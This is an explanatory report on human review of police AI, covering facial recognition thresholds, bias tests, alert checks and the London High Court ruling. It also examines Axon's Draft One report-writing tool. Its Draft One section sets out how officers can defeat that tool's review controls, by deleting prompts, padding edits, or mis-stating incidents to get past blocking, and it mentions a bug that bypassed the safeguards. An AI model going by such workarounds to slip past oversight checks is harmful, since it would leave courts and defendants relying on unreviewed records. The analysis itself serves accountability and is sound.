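The Home Office published the test results in December 2025 with a summary that said the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The summary also said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. If the police use such a setting, the "limited set of circumstances" could include many ordinary searches.

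The Home Office's main defence was that people check every result. A trained operator and an investigating officer both look at each potential match, and investigators must find other evidence before acting. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the threshold then depends on how well they check, and a looser setting gives them more wrong faces to reject. The police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but they do not show how many people the police had questioned after a false match. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of these searches, and in November 2026 the inspectors reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

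The Home Office also bought new software, which Wilding and Boffey reported was due to become operational in 2026. A spokesperson told them it had "no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the department makes a narrower claim, that police can use the software "at settings with no significant demographic variation". This holds only if forces keep to those settings. If the new software also produces fewer leads at the fair setting, police will face the same pressure to loosen it as they did in 2024, when they gave in.

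Few people outside the police and the Home Office could have objected to that decision, because few knew about it. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, found out only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

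A threshold is easy to change quietly because the screen looks the same afterwards. Publishing it takes almost no effort. A government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists the threshold and the number of people on the watchlist for each use of cameras at the port of Holyhead. With those two figures and a laboratory test of the same software, an outsider can estimate how many false alerts to expect. The UK government's planned oversight body would have powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). That body could require forces to publish and explain changes to a threshold.

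### Showing officers the score

An officer might judge an alert better with the similarity score beside it, because the score lets them tell a match that barely passed the alert threshold from a strong one. The software has already calculated the score, so showing it takes little extra work.

A similarity score of 75 does not mean a 75% chance that the match is right, even though it looks like a percentage. Scores from different products are not comparable either. The cameras at Holyhead used a threshold of 0.64 and Essex Police use 55, but these numbers do not show which setting is stricter.

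The laboratory's results for Corsight show how much an officer could learn from the score if it were presented in a better form. In the invented crowd, with 18,000 photographs on the watchlist and a threshold of 50, the alerts divide roughly as follows.

| Score | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or above | 43 | 5 | 90% |
| 55 to 60 | 1 | 13 | 9% |
| 50 to 55 | 1 | 35 | 3% |

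Here, an alert scoring 57 is probably wrong and one scoring 62 is probably right, even though the scores are close. The false alert in Essex on 23 August 2025 scored 55.19, which is in the band where about one alert in ten would be right. A display could show this in words, such as "about 1 in 10 alerts like this is correct". The agency would have to calculate the rate for its own watchlist and update it as results came in, because the rate depends on how many wanted people pass the camera.

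A high score does not guarantee a correct match. In the laboratory, no false alert scored above 61, but the Essex alert of 26 August scored 75.46 and was for the wrong person. An officer who had learned that scores above 60 are usually right would have trusted that alert more than any of the others. Scores can help officers doubt weak matches, but they may also discourage officers from questioning an alert with a high score.

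### The case for giving reasons

Designers of explainable AI want software to give a reason along with its output. They argue that people cannot make an informed decision about advice they do not understand, and will either ignore it or follow it blindly. If officers can see why the software recommends something, they can check whether the reason fits the case. The approach has had some success outside policing. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), cite research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, but also a study in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

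A global explanation describes how a system works in general, while a local explanation gives the reason for one output. Officers deal with individual cases, so local explanations should suit them better. Research on non-technical users suggests that a good explanation is short, uses everyday language and shows why the system produced this output rather than the alternative.

Selten and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. In an online survey, the officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help seal off the area. For each crime, a map showed two locations where they could intercept the offenders, and a mock AI system recommended one.

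The researchers had interviewed officers to find out which location most would choose by instinct. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because robbers tend to flee in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either that location or the other one, and gave a reason about half the time. The reason for the motorway location was that robbery suspects often escape that way.

The officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The table shows the average for the 294 completed cases.

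| Advice | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the officers' expected instinct | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice about 0.4 points more, a statistically significant difference. Trust was about 0.13 points higher on average when the system gave reasons, but that difference could easily be chance. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of going where the system recommended, though the true increase could be close to zero.

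Selten and colleagues conclude that officers show confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports what they already think, more than automation bias. This would help when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but it would also mean that fair advice from the software fails to change a prejudiced officer's mind.

The paper states that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought, but the results support a milder conclusion. Officers trusted both kinds of advice, and trusted confirming advice a little more. Even unexplained advice against their instinct scored 4.73, above the midpoint of 4. The researchers had planned to include cases with no AI advice but left them out of the analysis. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how often officers who followed matching advice would have gone to the same place anyway.

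The experiment also does not show that explanations are useless. The margin of error on their effect runs from a slight loss of trust to a gain of 0.4 points, which is as large as the effect of matching the officer's instinct. Explanations seemed to help most when the advice went against instinct, which is when an officer most needs them, but the sample was too small to tell this from chance. Neither location was the right answer, so the experiment could measure trust and agreement but not whether anyone's judgement improved.

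### More trust without better decisions

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a later experiment on the judgement of retired police officers and members of the public. They used a predictive policing system, which forecasts crime, with explanations in text, pictures or both. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions. None of the versions helped people to trust the system appropriately.

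This finding partly contradicts the Dutch result, since an explanation did raise trust among people with police experience. It is also more worrying for police work, because an officer who trusts a system more without getting better at judging its output will accept more of its errors.

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), two of whom had worked on the Dutch experiment, describe a better goal in their chapter *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*. They call it appropriate reliance, meaning that an officer neither stubbornly rejects AI advice nor complacently accepts it.

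Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose officers accept 80% of right alerts and 50% of wrong ones, and after the agency adds explanations, they accept 90% and 60%. They trust the system more and would probably rate it highly in a satisfaction survey, but they are no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. If they had still accepted 80% of right alerts but only 30% of wrong ones, the explanations would have helped them tell the difference, even though they trusted the system less overall.

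Members of the public also respond to explanations, perhaps too easily. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found in two experiments on police systems that advise citizens that explanations of any form raised people's trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort to explain, regardless of the content. This gives a police force that wants to be trusted little reason to make its explanations informative. A driver who wants to contest a stop needs a reason they can check and, if it is wrong, dispute, such as "the number plate matched a stolen car".

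Facial recognition is hard to explain, even to an officer. An officer can weigh a reason like the motorway against local knowledge, but a face match shows little more than that two sets of numbers are close. The officer can learn more from the conditions behind the match. A display could warn that the watchlist photograph is tiny or shows the face in profile, which would have applied to at least three of the four false alerts in Essex. The same warning would also appear beside some correct alerts, so before relying on it a force would need to test whether officers doubted the wrong matches more than the right ones.

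## Checking a match or alert before officers act

When software flags a possible match, someone still has to compare the two faces and decide whether to approach the person. Police forces present this human check as a central safeguard against the software's mistakes. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley stresses that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. The check can fail when a resemblance that misled the software also misleads the officers, or when officers have doubts but question the person anyway.

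### One alert in Dorset

Dorset Police's policy *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) took effect on 16 July. Suppose a woman walks past a camera van in Bournemouth, and the software compares her face with a watchlist photograph of someone wanted by a court. The similarity score is above the force's threshold of 0.64, so the system raises an alert.

A superintendent or more senior officer has authorised the deployment in writing, and staff have finished the watchlist within the previous 24 hours. The alert goes to the operator, a police officer or civilian employee who runs the system, and shows the face from the video, the watchlist photograph and the match score. The operator compares the faces and considers what might have misled the software, such as strong sunlight, a partly hidden face or an old photograph.

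The operator can dismiss the alert as false. Otherwise, it goes to an engagement officer, who makes the final decision on whether to approach the woman. The policy is a little unclear about whether both must always review the alert, because its summary of the process names the reviewer as "LFR Operator / LFR Engagement Officer". They have to work quickly, since the woman is still walking.

London's procedure is similar. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Metropolitan Police's policy, quotes the policy's rules for alerts. Officers must not approach someone automatically because of an alert, but the "general expectation" is that they will do so once they have compared the images and assessed any risk. This makes sense if a short conversation is the quickest way to settle a doubtful match, but the person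 approached may then have to resolve the officers' doubt for them.

Officers must offer the woman information, but Dorset's policy contains no script for that conversation. They carry leaflets about the system, her rights over her data and how to complain. They cannot make her show her face to the camera unless they have grounds to arrest her or an inspector has authorised officers to have face coverings removed.

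Under London policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone, and officers should make further enquiries first. If the person does not comply and an officer honestly believes that an immediate arrest or detention is necessary, officers can make those enquiries afterwards. Someone who refuses to cooperate because the match is wrong could therefore be detained sooner than someone who answers questions.

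Dorset's operators, engagement officers and commanders keep logs of each deployment. Within 31 days, the force publishes the deployment's date, time and place, and the number of alerts, people approached and arrests. The list of figures it must publish omits false alerts, although the policy elsewhere requires staff to record and report the false alert rate. The force does not delete all the data at the same time.

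| Data | When Dorset Police delete it |
|---|---|
| Face template of a passer-by who sets off no alert | Immediately |
| Face template of a passer-by who sets off an alert | Within 24 hours of the end of the deployment |
| Watchlist on the memory stick used to load it | Within 24 hours of the end of the deployment |
| CCTV footage | Within 31 days, unless an investigation or complaint requires it |

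Deleting the footage quickly protects the woman's privacy but could weaken any complaint she made later. After six weeks, the footage would normally be gone, and an investigator would depend on the officers' logs to find out why they had approached her.

### Two people who check separately

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is stricter and bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule covers any action or decision based on the match, so it seems to apply to a stop as well as an arrest.

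However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Exempted police would still have to meet the Act's other oversight duties. A company that lawfully used the same kind of system would still need two reviewers.

Dorset's procedure can involve two people, but it probably would not meet the EU standard, which it does not have to meet because the UK is outside the EU. The engagement officer receives the alert after the operator has let it through, so they know a colleague found the match plausible. This makes it harder for them to judge the match separately.

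A second reviewer prevents some wrongful stops but also lets some wanted people go. The table shows how many people officers would approach on average in the invented crowd of 100,000 used earlier to compare thresholds, 50 of whom are on the watchlist. It assumes that each reviewer accepts 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, and that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Threshold | Reviewers who must agree | Wanted people approached | Other people approached |
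|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | One | 40.5 | 2.0 |
| Strict | Two | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Loose | One | 42.8 | 20.0 |
| Loose | Two | 38.5 | 4.0 |

With a second reviewer, the police miss about four more wanted people at either threshold. They also make 16 fewer wrongful stops at the loose threshold, but only one or two fewer at the strict one. A force with very few false alerts can therefore reasonably argue that a second check is disproportionate, but this argument is much weaker for a force that has loosened its threshold to get more matches.

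The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because both reviewers look at the same two pictures. A resemblance that misleads one reviewer, such as between two brothers, may well mislead the other. The second reviewer would add more by checking something else, such as the wanted person's recorded height or tattoos.

A second check need not take much longer. The system could send the alert to both reviewers at once, without showing them each other's answers, and tell officers to approach only if both accepted it. The delay would then depend on the slower reviewer. The force would need another trained person at each deployment, which may be a bigger obstacle than the lost seconds.

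### How often officers catch a false alert

Police forces usually describe the accuracy of the whole system, which doesn't show much about the human check. Holgate and Farbey's judgment contains one of the few useful figures. From 1 January to 10 October 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded 12 false alerts, and officers engaged with the person in eight of those cases but not in the other four.

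So the check prevented at most four of the twelve possible wrongful stops. It may have prevented fewer, because officers might have lost sight of some of those four people instead of deciding the match was wrong. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they do not support the idea that reviewers reject most false alerts before anyone is stopped.

Dorset's policy includes a better way of measuring this. The system false alert rate is the number of false alerts as a share of the faces scanned, and the operational false alert rate includes only those that remain after the operator's review. The gap between them shows how many errors the operator removed. If all four of the people in London walked on because a reviewer had rejected the match, the system count would be 12 and the operational count 8. A force that publishes only the operational rate will look more accurate than one that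 publishes only the system rate, even if they use the same software and their officers are equally careful.

Neither rate measures how often reviewers wrongly dismiss a correct alert. Under Dorset's definitions, an alert counts as false if the operator decides that the faces differ and nobody approaches the person. If the operator is wrong, a wanted person walks away and the error counts as the software's. Dorset plans to measure how often the software misses people by adding officers or staff to a special watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. A force could test its reviewers in a similar way by mixing in staged alerts, some correct and some incorrect, without telling them which are which.

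### What the deployment figures leave out

The table gives recent figures for live facial recognition in England. A dash means the judgment or announcement did not include that figure.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | – | – | 1 per 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts | – |
| London, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | – | 453 | 0 | – |
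| London, 2025 | Over 3 million | – | 12 | – |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | – | – | 173 |
| Essex, 22 deployments after the restart in April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 57 |

The Croydon arrests appear in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), and the number of faces comes from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Essex figures come from the company announcement discussed earlier. The number 173 appears twice by coincidence.

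Rowley says that more than three million faces produced only 12 false alerts. That is about one in 250,000 faces, but like the national limit of 1 in 1,000, it measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, not the share of alerts that are false. The count probably also includes many people more than once, such as commuters who pass the same cameras on different days.

The false alert rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the first row of the table, it is one per 33,435 faces scanned, but one in 48 alerts. Rowley's statement doesn't include the total number of alerts for 2025, though other evidence allows a rough estimate. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the court case, analysed 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The deployments scanned about 1.7 million people and on average found 0.06% of the people on the watchlist,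 or about nine people per deployment and one for every 1,400 scanned. At that rate, scanning three million faces would produce about 2,000 correct alerts, and about 0.6% of all alerts would be false.

That would be a very good result, and the improvement since early 2024 is probably real. If 2.1% of alerts had still been false, the chance of finding no false alerts among the next 453 would have been less than 1 in 10,000. A likely reason for the improvement is that the force raised its threshold in July 2024. But a reviewer who approved every alert without looking would also be right more than 99% of the time. The overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are careful, and a long run of correct alerts may make them less careful.

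Rowley's 12 false alerts are for the whole of 2025, but the judgment gives the same number for the period up to 10 October. Either there were no more false alerts in the last 12 weeks of the year, or his statement compares the number of faces for the full year with the false alerts for about nine months.

Arrest figures leave out the people whom officers correctly identified and then let go. The Home Office reports that at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification requirements. The other 79, or 92%, were apparently complying with the rules that officers checked. Checking that sex offenders keep to their conditions may well be worthwhile, but all 86 would presumably count as correct alerts, so the 79 stops would appear in neither the false alert figures nor the arrest figures.

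The Metropolitan Police also report more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. About a third of those arrested are therefore not counted as charged or cautioned. Their arrests were not necessarily mistakes, because some may have been wanted on warrants and needed no new charge.

The Home Office credits the Croydon pilot not only with arrests but also with a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to say how much of the fall the cameras caused.

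### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, according to Holgate and Farbey. They still questioned him and made him prove his identity, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone. The officers ended the stop after considering the information about his brother on the Police National Computer.

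The software's mistake is easy to understand, and the officers' comparison of the faces partly worked, because it left them in doubt. Given that doubt, they could have let Thompson go unless they found further evidence against him. Instead, he had to supply evidence that he was somebody else, which might have been much harder for a person without a passport photograph on their phone.

Information on the police computer helped to end the stop, so checking it sooner might have shortened the encounter or prevented it. Officers cannot always do this while a suspect is walking through a crowd. But once the officers had stopped Thompson, they could have checked the computer before asking for his fingerprints.

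The force replaced its policy in September 2024, and that December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. In return, he withdrew his claim about the use of facial recognition on him that day, so no court decided whether this use had breached his rights. He says the stop left him angry and distressed, and that he is scared of being wrongly identified again.

The force says none of the 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. SC Media reports that the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch cites the case of a man wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. Both statements can be true, since the arrest may have happened in another year or followed a search of recorded images.

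### Stops that a better comparison would not prevent

Some people attract police attention without setting off an alert. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, said in a witness statement that she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras. She said one officer accepted that a passer-by was legally entitled to cover their face but called it "suspicious activity" that justified an attempt to stop them. The court refused to admit the statement because the case concerned the wording of the policy, not how officers applied it, so her account went untested.

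If the account is accurate, reviewers could not have prevented that stop, because there was no match to review. The account also weakens the claim that people can opt out by avoiding the cameras, since doing so would give officers a reason to take an interest in them. Dorset's policy partly addresses this by requiring commanders to tell officers that people have no general duty to cooperate in having their image captured.

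Officers can also approach the wrong person after a correct alert, as may have happened in Essex. Even if a reviewer compares the two photographs correctly, an officer could lose the person in the crowd and stop someone in a similar coat. Comparing the person with the face on the alert once more before speaking to them might prevent this, and would take a few seconds.

Fixed cameras may make such mistakes more likely. In Croydon, staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers on the ground looked for the matched people. An operator in a van may be able to look up from the screen and point someone out, which an operator in a distant control room cannot do.

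### The challenge in the High Court

Thompson and Carlo continued with a challenge to the new policy. They accepted that the police may use live facial recognition, but argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use it. If it did, it would violate the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights, because any interference with those rights must have a clear enough basis in law. A policy fails this test if the people applying it, rather than the rules, decide how far their power extends.

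The argument had succeeded before. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the force could put its cameras. The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 is much more specific. It permits live facial recognition only in these circumstances:

- at crime hotspots, or at places where missing people are likely to be;
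- to protect critical national infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat to public safety;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a person eligible for a watchlist is likely to be.

The dispute was mainly about crime hotspots. A hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or how fast it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. To find them, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres wide. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts the score for the surrounding hexagons.

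Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the claimants, calculated that hotspots could cover 47% of the force's area, or 85% with their access routes included. The police replied that hotspots covered 25%, and that the places within them where cameras could go made up only 7.6% of London.

These figures are less contradictory than they look. If a quarter of areas qualify for their crime rate and a quarter because crime is rising, the total will be between 25% and 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Utley's 47% is near the top of that range and the police figure is at the bottom. The 7.6% excludes houses, gardens and rivers from the area where cameras could go, but apparently not from the total area of London. When Utley counted only roads and paths in both areas, he got 62%. The share of roads and paths is more useful to someone who wants to know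 how much of their walk across London could pass police cameras.

The judges rejected the challenge on 21 April 2026. They considered the percentages irrelevant, because a policy can cover a large area and still have clear rules. The policy also limits who may be on the watchlist and requires a senior officer to decide that each deployment is proportionate. The claimants argued that letting officers use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot was too vague. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied to specific criteria, rather than one officer's hunch.

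The claimants also suspected that the force was using the same watchlist in different places, since some lists were exactly the same size. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence when each list had 10,000 to 17,000 names. But the judges reached no conclusion, because the claimants had not included the point in their formal case and the judges thought it concerned how the force applied the policy. The question still matters because the policy requires each watchlist to fit the purpose of the deployment.

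### What the ruling did not decide

The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) emphasises that the court did not judge the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the force's equality duty. They also did not challenge the rules for reviewing alerts, so the ruling is not evidence that the human check works. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

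The judges were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful, and said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds". Accounts of the ruling sometimes go further. The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal* quotes this passage but reports that the judges rejected the contention that the technology is biased.

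Rowley called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety" and said it showed that fairness and accuracy had been part of the design from the start. The ruling supports his claim that the policy is lawful and contains safeguards, but the accuracy evidence went largely unchallenged, and the judges did not examine how officers handle alerts on the street. Rowley also says around 80% of Londoners support the technology, and he urges Parliament not to over-regulate it.

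Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated. The force instead plans to put fixed cameras in London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media. The judges declined to consider the possible consequences of permanent systems like the one in Croydon, which they regarded as speculation about the future, so the April ruling does not settle how the law applies to the planned cameras.

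### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The UK still has no specific law on facial recognition, so police forces rely on their general policing powers, data protection and human rights law, a code of practice on surveillance cameras, and their own policies. The government consulted on a new framework between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its response on 4 November.

The Home Office intends to give the police specific powers and obligations in law. According to its announcement, the planned oversight body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. A new code of practice would set standards for every force, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.

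The law would also require facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that police use it only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. How much this restricts police depends on the final wording, because wanted people could be present in almost any town centre. The part of London's policy that covers specific intelligence is stricter, requiring that a person is likely to be there.

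The announcement proposes no rule on how many people must check an alert or what officers should do when they doubt a match. In it, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomes having a real police officer make the final decision. A person also made the final decision in Thompson's case, so the code would need to require more than that. It could require two separate reviews, and require officers to let someone go if they doubt the match and have no other grounds for suspicion.

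William Webster, the government's independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly supports the plans. But in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what meaningful oversight will look like in practice and whether the new body will have enough resources. He has also watched recent deployments and seen that practice differs between forces. Someone who sets off a false alert may therefore be treated differently depending on which force operates the cameras.

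When Webster wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. Eight days later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. As a result, many more officers will be reviewing alerts before Parliament has decided what that review should involve.

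## Reviewing police reports drafted by AI

Software now writes the first draft of some police reports, which an officer then corrects and signs. Human review ought to work better here than with facial recognition alerts, because the officer has a desk, a recording and usually much more time, rather than having to decide while someone is walking past. The fullest public documentation covers Draft One, which turns body camera audio into a written account of the incident. It is made by Axon, the US company that also makes Tasers and body-worn cameras. Such tools are still spreading. For example, *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) describes a "small but growing" number of departments in Michigan using them.

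An error in a police report can do lasting harm to the person it describes. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it influences pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. The officer can correct the draft, and the agency can decide how hard to push officers to check it, but a driver the officer stopped can do neither and may not know that software wrote the first version.

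### From recording to report

Suppose an officer stops a driver for a broken tail light, talks to him about searching the car, and lets him go with a warning. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, sets out these steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and states the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
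3. The officer picks a length, from about 200 words to 600–800.
4. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
5. The software writes a draft, which the officer can lengthen, shorten, discard or insert into the report.
6. The officer edits the text, with the transcript available alongside, and types their name under a statement. They then copy the text into the agency's records system or, if the agency uses Axon's own records software, submit the report to a supervisor.

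Draft One does not analyse the video, so a nod, a shove or a knife on the passenger seat gets into the draft only if somebody mentions it. The speech recognition can transcribe a name wrongly, and the language model can misinterpret a correct transcript. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a person who keeps saying "yeah" to show they are listening. If the software treated this as agreement, the report of the tail-light stop could wrongly state that the driver had consented to a search.

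Axon advises officers to describe events aloud and to repeat back what people tell them, partly because the camera picks up the wearer's voice best. This should produce a better transcript, but it also gives the officer more influence over the record. If the officer misstates a driver's answer and the driver doesn't object, the draft may contain the officer's version. If the driver speaks another language, the draft may depend on the officer's spoken translation.

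Axon states on its product page that it has turned off the software's "creativity" to prevent speculation. That may reduce invention, but it does not stop the software from treating unrelated speech in the transcript as part of the incident. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that AI software in Heber City, Utah, picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog.

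### What can get past each control

Draft One has five controls meant to make officers review a draft or to prevent the software's use in certain cases. A sixth setting saves the original draft so that others can examine it later.

| Control | Who decides | Default | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed gaps | Built in | On | Wrong facts; gaps that the officer deletes without filling |
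| Planted absurd errors | Agency | Optional | A wrong name or number plate |
| Minimum share of changed words | Agency | Optional | Text that nobody has read |
| Signed acknowledgement | Built in; agency can change the wording | On | A signature without a review |
| Blocking by incident type, charge or arrest | Agency | Felonies and arrests blocked | An incident that the officer has described wrongly |
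| Keeping the original draft | Agency | Off | Whatever the officer typed or dictated before the draft |

The software puts a bracketed prompt beginning with "INSERT" where the audio lacks necessary information. An officer cannot submit the report while a prompt remains but, as EFF notes, can quickly delete it. Prompts appear only where the software has detected a gap, so they will not mark an error that it has stated as fact.

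The planted errors are deliberately silly. One of Axon's examples is a spy ring of highly trained squirrels. The errors appear only after the officer has inserted the draft into the report, and the officer must remove them before copying or submitting it. An officer can find errors this obvious with a quick skim, which could still miss a less obvious mistake such as a wrong digit in a number plate.

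Plausible planted errors would test officers' attention better, but they would be dangerous if left in a finished report. A believable false detail could count against a defendant, rather than just embarrass the police as a squirrel would. According to EFF, Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times. Agencies could use plausible errors more safely in exercises with invented incidents.

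In the standard acknowledgement, officers state that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it accurately represents their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. But a draft can include details the officer doesn't remember. Fortune (2024) describes a police sergeant in Oklahoma City whose AI draft mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had said aloud but he did not recall hearing. He was pleased, and the detail may well have been right. However, if he signed a statement like Axon's, he would be vouching for the software's account of the recording as his own memory. An officer who reads such a detail before testifying may also come to "remember" it.

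Blocking is the only one of these controls that does not depend on careful review. Unless the agency changes the settings, officers cannot use Draft One for felonies (the most serious class of crime in the US) or when there was an arrest. The agency can also block any of 12 incident types, such as domestic disputes or sexual offences.

The software relies on the officer's own description of the incident, so an officer who gets blocked can change the answers and try again. The audit trail records both attempts, but this helps only if someone reviews it. An honest answer can also become wrong later, if an officer uses AI to draft a report on an incident without an arrest and prosecutors then bring a felony charge. The case will then rest on a report that the default setting was meant to block.

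The signature rule also has a gap for agencies that copy drafts into another company's records system. Before they have to sign, officers can copy up to half of the draft, in pieces of up to 250 characters, and that half could easily include the disputed part of a stop.

### Changing 80 words

An agency that turns on the minimum change rule sets the threshold at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in the draft. It can block reports that fall short or only warn the officer. For a 400-word draft, an officer meets a 20% threshold by changing 80 words.

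Under Axon's rules, deleting or moving words counts as changing them. New text that replaces a bracketed prompt also counts, but removing the prompt or planted errors does not. The table applies these rules to five imaginary officers, counting each affected word once.

| What the officer does | Words that count | Meets the 20% rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves an 80-word paragraph and reads nothing else | 80 | Yes |
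| Deletes the last 80 words without reading them | 80 | Yes |
| Deletes 40 words of planted errors and changes nothing else | 0 | No |
| Watches the whole recording, corrects the number plate and the driver's surname, and fills two gaps with 30 words | 32 | No |
| Watches the whole recording and finds nothing wrong | 0 | No |

Both officers who checked the draft against the recording fail, while the two who rearranged or cut text without reading the rest pass. The rule measures how much an officer edits, which is a poor indicator of whether the officer checked the draft. The officer who changed 32 words would fail even at the 10% threshold. To reach 20%, this officer must change another 48 words that were already right, which could introduce mistakes.

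The rule also penalises accurate drafts, because the threshold stays the same however good the draft is. Axon encourages officers to supply extra details before the software writes the draft, so that it needs less revision. An officer who follows this advice has fewer useful changes to make.

A planned feature would make this worse. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains that Draft One will learn each agency's preferred style by comparing its drafts with the finished reports. The software will keep only patterns that appear in more than 60% of these pairs. Officers will then need to make fewer of the routine edits, such as swapping one term for another, that now help them reach the threshold. An agency could lower its threshold in response, but not below 10%.

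Requiring a minimum amount of editing still has some merit. A draft based only on sound will usually lack what the officer saw, so a report with no changes should be checked again. A warning suits this better than a block, because an officer with a good draft can carry on. Better still, the agency could send unchanged reports to a supervisor with the recording attached.

The software Axon plans to use to compare style could also measure checking directly, by counting how often officers correct names, times and quotations. An agency could then see how reliable the drafts are and which officers never correct anything. Axon instead plans to delete its working copies of the pairs within six hours and keep only the style rules.

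The audit trail already provides a crude test of whether officers read AI drafts before signing, because it records when an officer requests a draft and when they sign the acknowledgement. Someone reading 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds for a 400-word draft, so an officer who signs after 30 seconds has almost certainly not read it. A long gap is much weaker evidence that the officer did read it, because they may have been doing something else.

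### Which settings agencies choose

The officer decides whether to ask for a draft, what to add and whether to keep the result. The agency's administrators decide nearly everything else, and many agencies are poorly equipped to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so have very few IT specialists. Whoever sets up the software in such an agency may well keep the default settings.

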